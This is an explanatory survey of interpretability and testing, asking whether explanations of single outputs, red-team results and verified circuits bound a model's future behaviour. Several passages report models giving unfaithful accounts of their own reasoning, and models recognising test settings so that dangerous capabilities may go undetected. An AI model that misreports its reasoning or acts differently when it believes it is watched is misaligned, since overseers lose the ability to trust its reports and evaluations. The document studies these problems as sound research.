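# Does explaining individual model outputs guarantee anything about future behaviour?

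## What an explanation of one output is, and what a guarantee would be

Most widely used AI models are mathematical functions containing billions of numbers that are set by training rather than by hand. No one can tell just by reading these numbers why a particular question gets a particular answer. Interpretability, also called explainability, is the field of research that tries to find the reasons. Much of its work concerns single cases, such as why a model refused a certain loan application or ended a sentence with a certain word. An instance explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output on a particular input. People who read one usually also want to know what the model will do on an input that nobody has tried.

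### Four kinds of explanation

We can treat a model as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For a medical classifier, x might be a patient's record and f(x) either "disease" or "no disease". For a language model, x is a text and f(x) is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for explanation methods, simplifies this by using yes-or-no questions and defining f(x) as the probability that the language model answers yes. An instance explanation is about one pair, x and f(x), and researchers produce four main kinds.

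A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The widely used method LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed LIME explanations to students who had to predict a model's behaviour. One of their models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and each explanation listed five input features with their weights. An invented example is +0.3 for a master's degree and −0.2 for part-time hours. Such scores can fail to determine what the model will do even on similar inputs.

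A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for one in Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found units for Dallas that activated units for Texas, which, together with units for "capital", raised the probability of "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas units and switched on California units, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. This is good evidence that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin on this prompt, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts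 they tried. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples, but write that they cannot guarantee it.

In this literature, a feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers take to represent a concept, and a feature description is its label in words. Researchers usually write the label after reading texts on which the feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36+59. It was also active in a table of astronomical observation times and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, as the label implies. The description was therefore accurate even on inputs very unlike a sum. But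 it covers only what the feature computes once it is active, and nobody could have worked out from the label that the feature would be active in a bibliography.

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which four men die if the car continues straight and four women die if it swerves. The model's answer was to continue straight. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model's answer was to swerve into the men.

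Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. The explanation was about one dilemma, but its wording covered every dilemma with equal numbers on both sides. Mills and colleagues call an explanation local if it only describes behaviour close to the explained case, and global if it also describes behaviour further away. Explanations of single outputs are local by construction, but readers routinely treat them as global.

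### A forecast, a rate and a worst case

Conclusions about inputs not yet seen come in different strengths, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest guarantee is a forecast with measured accuracy. One person uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and another checks the predictions and reports, say, that 85% were right. This can be very useful, but it measures almost nothing about rare events. If a model gives a dangerous output on one input in a thousand, a forecaster who always predicts a safe output will score 99.9% and miss every dangerous case.

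A statistical bound limits how often something happens. For example, evidence might support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a model fails on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from a source D. The claim covers only inputs from D, so a failure rate of 0.3% on exam questions doesn't bound the rate on insurance claims. The bound also doesn't identify which inputs the model will fail on.

A worst-case bound guarantees that a model will not fail on any input in a specified set S. The bound involves no probabilities, and it holds even if an adversary picks the input from S. An example would be a proof that no change smaller than a given size, to any pixels of a given photograph, alters the model's classification of it.

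The stronger of these claims imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If S contains everything that D can produce, a worst-case bound over S makes the failure rate under D zero. A statistical bound of ε makes the forecast "no failure" right at least 1 − ε of the time. But forecast accuracy short of 100% can't rule out even one bad input. A guarantee about future behaviour has to be a statistical or worst-case bound on that behaviour, and an explanation can improve forecasts without providing such a bound.

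### Faithfulness and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be good. It is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be fluent and persuasive but unrelated to the model's computation.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning process and compare an explanation with it. Researchers use proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, reports that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model, loses information,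 and so will differ from the model's behaviour on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and over which region of inputs.

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their forward test, people study some examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In their counterfactual test, people see one input with its output and explanation, then predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input. People can often guess a model's behaviour quite well without explanations, so Hase and Bansal compared these scores with the same people's scores before they had seen any explanations. The difference is the simulatability gain. Later work defined a more formal measure of it.

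The two properties are necessarily linked to some extent. Mills and colleagues point out that a totally faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate prediction, so simulatability is necessary for having both. It is not sufficient, because a full copy of the model's numbers predicts the model perfectly but gives a human reader almost no understanding.

Addition is a less trivial case. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered 95 to 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But their trace of the computation showed one pathway estimating a total near 92 and another looking up the last digit that 6 and 9 produce, with the two combining to give 95. The self-explanation was therefore unfaithful. Yet a reader who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums wherever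 the model adds correctly, because both methods then give the same answer. The predictions would fail only where the model makes a mistake, and mistakes are what a reader worried about safety wants to foresee. Mills and colleagues kept questions with objective answers out of their test suite for a related reason. A good calculus lesson offered as an explanation would help predict the answers of a model that is good at calculus, without containing any information about the model.

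An explanation can be faithful without predicting what the model will do on another input. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which a model judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Even if that account is faithful, it doesn't settle how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill, because that depends on what the model has stored about the weight of a dollar bill.

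### What testing gives without any explanation

An easier alternative to explaining an output is to run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent draws from one source. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time, so n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a thousand tests, that limit is about 0.3%.

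The rule has long been used in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind it, that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful outputs from a model before release. If a model produces no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular benchmark, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%.

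These are real bounds on behaviour, and testers can get them without looking inside the model, but they are rather loose. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would allow up to 3,000 failures daily, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean results. The bounds also assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a template, and a model that handles one variation will tend to handle the others. By Kaur's rough correction, 1,000 prompts in families of 25 variations, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, are equivalent to about 290 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 1%.

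All of this holds for inputs from the same source as the tests. If later inputs come from a different source, a weaker bound may still hold. Suppose the new source makes no input more than k times as likely as the old source did. The failure rate is the total probability of all the inputs on which the model fails. Each term in that total grows by at most a factor of k, so the total does too. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) uses this step to show that a learned rule's error grows by at most such a factor, and the step works for any kind of failure. With k = 5, a bound of 0.3% becomes 1.5%. With k a little above 330, it passes 100% and is no longer informative. Using the rule requires a value for k, which is hard to get when the new source is whatever people will type next year.

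No value of k is large enough to cover inputs that the tests could never have drawn, so the tests give no bound for them. For example, a model could pass a million valid tests in English and fail on every request in Welsh. If the next users write in Welsh, the failure rate is 100%. Kaur makes the same point in general terms by placing all the failures in a region that the test source almost never reaches and the new source almost always does. There is some evidence that test inputs do differ from real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, though, and the benchmarks may well be more similar to the requests of real attackers.

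Tests are even weaker evidence of future behaviour when a model can recognise them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves differently on inputs that look like tests, adding more tests of the same kind does not help, because most real inputs do not look like tests.

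### Why safety researchers want more than tests

Tests cannot cover every future input, and the failures that safety researchers fear most are either very rare or would occur in situations that have not yet arisen. They hope that understanding the model will help with the cases that tests miss. An engineer who knows how a bridge carries weight can calculate the load that would break it without breaking it, and a researcher who knew how a model arrives at its outputs might similarly be able to predict its output on an untested input.

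Kaur calculates that with a budget of 100,000 prompts and a feared harm rate below roughly one in 70,000, a run with no harmful outputs cannot double the odds that the true rate is half the feared rate rather than the feared rate itself. For harms that rare, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence. Interpretability findings are one candidate, but Kaur calculates only how far test results can shift belief and leaves the same calculation for interpretability to future work.

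In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for explanations that let researchers anticipate failures before they show up in behaviour. They ask that such explanations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of the four common families of methods they assess meets all three standards. In one of their toy examples, a translation model picks the masculine form in Spanish whenever a certain internal unit is active. Every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, so "this unit detects doctors" and "this unit detects males" fit every observed case equally well. More cases from the same data cannot decide between the two descriptions, which give different predictions for the first female doctor.

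## Why an attribution score can leave nearby behaviour undetermined

The unit in the translation model was ambiguous because the data contained no female doctors. Attribution scores can be ambiguous even when the data have no such gap. Each score condenses a model's outputs on many inputs into one number, and very different models can produce the same number. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a large family of methods. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, someone who uses the scores for one input to predict the model's behaviour on nearby inputs may do no better than guessing.

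### How the scores add up

The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods. Both start from a baseline, which is either a single reference input, such as an all-black image, or a collection of them, such as the training data. They take the difference between the model's outputs on the explained input and on the baseline, and divide it among the input features.

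SHAP switches the input features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For example, a loan model might give a baseline applicant an approval score of 0.2. Switching only income to the real applicant's value raises the score to 0.5, switching only savings raises it to 0.3, and switching both raises it to 0.9. Income therefore adds 0.3 if it is switched first and 0.6 if it is switched second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. Savings add 0.4 if switched second but only 0.1 if switched first, so their SHAP value is 0.25. When the baseline is a collection of inputs, the output at each step is an average over the collection.

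Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradient, a list of slopes giving how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. It follows the straight line from the baseline b to the explained input x and averages the slopes along the way. The score of input feature j is

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average slope of f in input feature j between b and x).

Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the whole difference in output:

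φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline).

In the loan example, 0.45 + 0.25 is 0.7, the gap between 0.9 and 0.2. Both methods are also linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the models' attributions. The proof applies linearity to models that add up separate functions of single input features, so each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including these two, tend to produce similar attributions, so switching to another such method is unlikely to help much.

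*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that dividing one prediction among the input features is a different task from working out how the prediction would change if a feature changed. The loan applicant's 0.45 for income is a share of the gap between the predictions for this applicant and the baseline. It does not show that a higher income would help, because that is a claim about another input.

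### Models that share a score

The simplest case has one input feature, with a baseline of 0 and an explained input of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.4 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −2, passing through 1 at x = 1 and continuing down. Model C rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models. For model B, Integrated Gradients computes this score by multiplying each slope by the distance it covers and adding the results, which gives 1.75 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.

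| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If x is an applicant's savings and the output is an approval score, an applicant at x = 1 who saves a little more raises their score under model A, lowers it under model B and leaves it unchanged under model C. The attribution is correct for all three models, since each output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but it doesn't determine how the output changes as x increases past 1.

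Even when a feature's score is zero, a small change to that feature can change the output sharply. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, give the example f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both input features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the SHAP value of x₁ is zero, but the slope in that direction is −2π, or about −6.3, which is as steep as it gets. Enouen and Liu describe a SHAP value as a height that people misread as a slope.

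### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the scores and has to accept or reject some claim about the model, such as the claim that raising a certain input feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the lowest chance, among all models for which the claim is true, that the reader accepts it. Specificity is the lowest chance, among all models for which the claim is false, that the reader rejects it.

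A perfect reader would score 100% on both. A reader who ignores the explanation and accepts the claim with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. The main theorem is that nobody can do better from complete and linear attributions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

This applies to several questions that people commonly use attributions to answer. One is whether moving an input feature a given distance changes the output by more than a given amount. Another is recourse, or whether a person would do better by raising a feature or lowering it. A third is whether the model ignores a feature near the explained input, as people hope it will when the feature is spurious.

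The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the explained input and vary freely further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. If the whole baseline were inside it, the scores would depend only on nearby behaviour and might provide some information about it.

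To prove the theorem, we choose any behaviour near the explained input (rising, falling or flat in each input feature) and any list of scores, then build a model that has both. The model is a sum of functions f₁, f₂ and so on, each using a single input feature. By linearity and completeness, the score of input feature j is then fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. Close to the explained input, fⱼ must follow the chosen behaviour. Further away, we can raise or lower fⱼ until its baseline average produces the chosen score.

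For example, suppose fⱼ equals 1 at the explained input and averages 1 over the half of the baseline that lies nearby. A score of −2 requires an overall baseline average of 3, so we can get this score by making fⱼ average 5 over the other half, without changing fⱼ near the explained input.

Any scores are therefore compatible with any of these local behaviours, so some model for which the claim is true has the same scores as some model for which it is false. Whoever reads those scores accepts the claim with the same probability, q, in both cases. Sensitivity is then at most q and specificity at most 1 − q, so they add up to at most 1.

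The obvious rule, that a positive score means the output is rising, does worse than guessing by this standard. Model B has a positive score, but its output is falling. Negating model B's output gives a model with a score of −1 whose output is rising. The rule gets both models wrong, so its sensitivity and specificity are both zero.

Even with a worst-case result, the rule might be right for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average case for a simple class of polynomials, and found that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. The upper end of that range is no better than guessing. The sign does improve a forecast when it is wrong only 25% of the time, but that still doesn't bound what the model will do.

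### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

Nobody trains a model to look like model B. The theorem covers every model in a class, but training might only ever produce models on which attributions work well. Theorems about the whole class can't settle whether it does.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight datasets, comparing what the attributions implied with what the networks did near the explained inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. So the problem can occur in trained networks as well as in functions designed to cause it, although results from a handful of networks can't show how common it is among trained models in general.

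Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show such a failure in a model that predicts chronic heart disease. They took one patient and the 50 most similar patients and plotted the SHAP value of age against age. The values rose with age, so a doctor reading the plot would expect the predicted risk to go up if the patient were older. But when they varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. This can happen because the plot shows only the score for age, while the scores of other features can also change with age. For instance, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only in patients of a certain age.

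An interaction occurs when the influence of one input feature depends on the value of another. The loan model has one, because income adds 0.3 without savings and 0.6 with them. SHAP splits the extra 0.3 evenly between the two features, and nobody can recover it from their scores.

Enouen and Liu test how much interactions between input features matter on a given dataset by comparing the complex model with a generalized additive model (GAM), which has no interactions because it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. If a GAM can match the complex model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, they regard SHAP as generally trustworthy on that data. On a dataset of hourly bicycle hire, a GAM had an error of 17.4% and a neural network 6.6%. Adding 20 interactions to the GAM, each among at most three features, reduced its error to 6.2%. In predicting the type of tree on a patch of forest,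 the GAM was 72.4% accurate and the network 80.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, an image network that could only add up separate patches of the picture identified 33.2% correctly, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary network.

The gap is largest for images, and Enouen and Liu describe it as extremely large for practical tasks in both vision and language, though they acknowledge that better training might narrow it. Their check is more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out, because a GAM with equal accuracy shows only that some additive model fits the data. The network could still be computing a different function that agrees with the GAM on those data.

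Attribution scores can also fail for functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs such a function for every even number of input features from four up. On some input to each function, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one has a score of zero. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the output. These functions are constructions too, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in trained models.

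Some models may also be odd on purpose, and cryptographic work shows that no feasible inspection can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour.

### What knowledge of the model restores

These results all assume that the reader knows little about the model in advance. If the reader knows that the model is linear, then f(x) is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, and the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline average. A feature that lies 2 above the average and has a score of 0.3 must therefore have a weight of 0.15. A reader who recovers every weight this way, and knows the output on one input, can calculate the output on any other. This guarantee comes mostly from knowing that the model is linear, since the scores supply only the weights.

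For smooth nonlinear models, the gradient at the explained input does better than SHAP or Integrated Gradients on local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it answers them correctly for small enough changes to the input. How small depends on how quickly the model's slope changes. At x = 1 the slope of model B is −2, which correctly implies that lowering x a little raises the output. The output stays above its starting value of 1 until x falls to about 0.57. Below that, the output is lower than it was at the start, which can't be inferred from the slope at x = 1.

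If the reader knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change, they can calculate a safe distance within which the direction of the output's change is certain. Without such a limit, no distance is safe. Suppose the slope can change by at most β per unit of distance. Over a distance s, the output can then differ from the straight-line prediction by at most βs²/2. If the slope at the explained input is g, the direction of change is certain when |g|s is greater than βs²/2, so s must be below 2|g|/β. For example, a slope of −2 and a β of 10 give a safe distance of 0.4. This is a worst-case bound on behaviour obtained partly from an explanation.

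Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this dependence on prior knowledge into a general theory. They start with all the models that the reader considers possible and that give the known output on the explained input. An explanation rules out every model that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less flexible than before, where flexibility means how well its members can fit random labels on random inputs. (The technical name for this measure is Rademacher complexity.)

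Gradients are not informative over the class of all differentiable functions. If a function fits the random labels, changing it only in a tiny region around the explained input can make its gradient there match the explanation, and it will still fit the labels. Even functions that stay within a small distance ε of a straight line have this problem, because the gradient reflects the slope of tiny ripples rather than that of the line. At least with one input feature, an attribution is more reliable for these functions because it measures the rise from baseline to input, which the ripples can change by at most 2ε. Gradients can therefore mislead where attributions are reliable, and the reverse can also happen.

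Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values can also leave nearby behaviour undetermined when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though SHAP draws on the model's outputs over a wide range of inputs. A decision tree uses a series of threshold questions to divide inputs into boxes, and gives each box one output. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample of other points using boxes small enough to avoid every point that shares a coordinate with the input. A known limit on the tree's depth also limits the number of boxes, and SHAP then becomes informative.

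Günther and colleagues note that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together is uninformative too, so collecting more doesn't overcome the negative results. The positive results are weaker than they may sound, because an explanation counts as informative even if it reduces flexibility by a minute amount. The theory does not yet measure how much a reader learns, so it can't establish which values of β leave gradients useful in practice.

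Enouen and Liu dispute what the original theorem shows about SHAP. They argue that its tests concern how the model's output changes as a feature varies, whereas SHAP values describe the output at a single input. Computing the SHAP values at every point as a feature varies gives curves that answer all the questions the single explanation could not. This is correct, but the method no longer predicts the model's behaviour. By completeness, the SHAP values at each point add up to the model's output there minus a constant, so anyone who has the curves has already run the model on all the nearby inputs in question.

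Their criticism of SHAP is about interactions, which tests that change one input feature at a time cannot detect. They prove that SHAP values traced in this way can settle every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions. The 2025 paper by Günther and colleagues shows that a single set of SHAP values is uninformative even about additive models, which have no interactions, if the function for each feature can be arbitrarily jagged. This is because you can't infer a jagged curve's height at age 44 from its height at 43.

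Another possible response is to give up completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method that does this, citing the impossibility theorem as a main motivation. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but showing that the method's scores determine nearby behaviour takes a separate argument.

Even a reader who knows enough about one model may have to start again when its developer retrains it. When some input features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in this case, no ranking of features by importance can order every pair of features, be faithful to each model and stay the same across all the models. A proof checker has verified the result.

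### Adding a region to the explanation

A developer who can't promise that the whole model is simple may still be able to promise that an explanation changes little within some region. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative if they come with such a region and a small enough tolerance for how much each value can change within it. This follows from completeness, the property that the output equals the sum of the SHAP values plus a constant. The output can therefore change by at most the sum of the tolerances. With ten input features and a tolerance of 0.01 for each, the output can't change by more than 0.1 anywhere in the region.

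This too is a real bound on behaviour, but it comes from the guarantee of stability. Someone who knew directly that the output varies by at most 0.1 in the region would have the same bound without the SHAP values. The guarantee also has to hold at every point in the region, and computing one explanation does not establish that.

Günther and colleagues propose that developers attach an explanation card to each explanation, stating which conclusions a reader may draw from it. Their card for the heart-disease model plots the SHAP values of similar patients. To check the trend directly, they also vary the age at each point in the region and draw the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as an envelope around the plot. If the envelope is narrow, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with age. If it is wide, as it was for the patient whose risk fell, the doctor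 knows to ignore the trend.

The paper that introduces the card also derives a limit on the error of reading the plots this way. If other input features account for a variance of at most ε in each SHAP value within the region, an additive model matches the real model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of input features. For ten input features and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1. The limit applies to the average error over the region, so the prediction for a single patient can be further off.

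The envelope requires running the model on altered inputs, and those runs alone may answer a reader's specific question. To find out whether raising an input feature helps, one can run the model on random nearby inputs with higher and lower values of that feature and compare the average outputs. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true averages differ by 0.1, a standard inequality guarantees that about 300 runs on each side will pick the right direction with 95% probability. A difference of 0.02 requires about 7,500 runs on each side. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and show that repeated queries can outperform attribution methods. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also run the model many times for each explanation, so the number of runs is less of a drawback than it seems.

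Repeatedly querying a model near the explained input can show that raising a feature improves the result on average. Like any random test, though, it can miss a narrow range of values where raising the feature makes the result worse. Ruling out such a range requires a proof that covers every input in the neighbourhood, which methods for certified local explanations try to provide.

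## Guarantees for inputs close to the explained one

A certified local explanation specifies a region, the set of inputs to which it applies, and includes a proof that it holds for every input in that region. Early explanations with regions relied on sampling, and researchers could prove little about them.

### Rules that state where they apply

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains an output with an if-then rule, called an anchor. In one example, a model that classified reviews as positive or negative rated "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor was that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will rate it positive. The rule does not cover reviews that lack one or both words.

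Ribeiro and colleagues measure two properties of each anchor on altered copies of the input. Among the copies that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same output as the original. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. Nobody can compute precision exactly for a complex model, so the method samples copies until the results support, with 95% confidence, a precision above a threshold, which they set at 95%. It then picks the passing rule with the highest coverage. Coverage can take a lot of computation for text, so the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out, because shorter rules tend to cover more.

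An anchor therefore puts a statistical bound of 5% on the share of altered copies within the region that get a different output. Like the bounds from red-teaming, this one comes from running the model. For a rule chosen in advance, about 60 runs without an exception would be enough to establish it. The bound holds only for copies generated in the same way, and these can be quite artificial. For images, the method keeps some patches of the original and pastes another picture over the rest.

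Across three datasets and three types of model, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on real records that the method had not used. A single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the records on average. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the records.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict models' outputs on new cases, and let them answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for a model that predicted income, the students made a prediction in 43% of cases and were always right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were right. Much of an anchor's benefit seems to be that people know when not to use it.

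Anchors are least useful for inputs near the model's decision boundary. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record changed the prediction. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age bracket, race, occupation and education, so it applied to very few other people.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The proof uses tiny boxes, as the one for SHAP does. A deep enough tree can have the stated precision and still make almost any finite set of new inputs exceptions to the anchor. A precision of exactly 1 rules out such boxes, so the anchor is informative.

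This theorem is about what can happen, however unlikely. If the precision is 95%, the chance that ten random copies satisfying the rule are all exceptions is about one in ten trillion. So an anchor can support a bound on the rate of exceptions, but a worst-case bound requires a precision of 1, which sampling cannot establish.

### Proving that part of an input fixes the output

A formally sufficient explanation is a subset of the input features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) proves that such an explanation is an anchor with a precision of exactly 1. The precision stays at 1 however the altered inputs are generated, as long as they stay within the allowed range.

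Researchers use a neural network verifier to check whether a subset is sufficient. This program tries to determine whether any input in a given set makes the network produce an unwanted output. Here the set contains every allowed input that shares the chosen values, and an unwanted output is any answer other than the original one.

The set is usually infinite, so the verifier calculates ranges instead of trying each input. Suppose two units in a network both output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, where x lies between −1 and 1. The network's output is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't rule out a negative output. It can then split the problem into two cases. When x is positive, both units equal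 x, and otherwise both are 0, so they cancel out and the output is 0.5 in either case.

Each further unit of this kind may require another split, which can double the number of cases. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all of them. Practical verifiers use tighter estimates of the ranges to avoid most splits.

Finding a short explanation requires many such checks. One method starts with all input features fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping a feature free if the verifier can still prove that the answer stays the same. A single pass over a 28 × 28 image takes 784 checks. Freeing more features makes the explanation shorter and the region the guarantee covers larger. If every feature can be freed, the explanation is empty, but the guarantee covers the whole allowed range.

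*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes how far these methods have scaled. Much of the work on guaranteed explanations has dealt with simpler models, such as decision trees and linear models, because such explanations take so much computation. Several groups have extended it to neural networks. The leading verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, and routinely prove that moderately large image networks give the same answer when the input changes slightly. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, remain a major challenge, and the largest have many billions of parameters.

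### Proving that a circuit agrees with the model

Hadad and colleagues apply verifiers to circuits. Researchers normally test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the values of all components outside it with constants, such as zero or an average, and comparing the result with the full model's output. Even if the patched and full models agree on every tested input, they may disagree on a slightly different one.

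Let f_G be the full model and f_C the circuit with everything outside it patched. Take some known inputs and draw a ball of radius ε around each, containing every input in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in any of the balls,

where δ is a chosen tolerance. For classifiers, Hadad and colleagues mostly compare a single number, the score that each network gives to the correct class.

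A verifier normally checks one network, but this claim is about two, so Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit and the full model into a single network that feeds the same input to both and outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then checks whether any input in the balls can make the two sets of scores differ by more than δ.

The choice of patching values raises a similar problem, because a circuit might agree with the model when the components outside it are set to zero but disagree when they take other values. A circuit is patching-robust if, on each known input, it stays within δ of the model for every set of values that the outside components take when the full model runs on an input from a given region. To check this, Hadad and colleagues give the known input to the circuit half of the combined network and any input from the region to the full-model half, and copy the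 outside components' values from the model to the circuit.

To find a circuit, they started with the whole model and removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could still prove agreement. They compared this with an ordinary search that checks agreement only on the known inputs. Each circuit was found for three correctly classified images of one class or, in the runway task, three images on which the model's error was small. The table gives the results for input-robustness, with circuit sizes averaged over at least 100 circuits per task.

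| Task | Components in the model | Radius ε | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, ordinary and proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 units | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
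| Aircraft position on a runway (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

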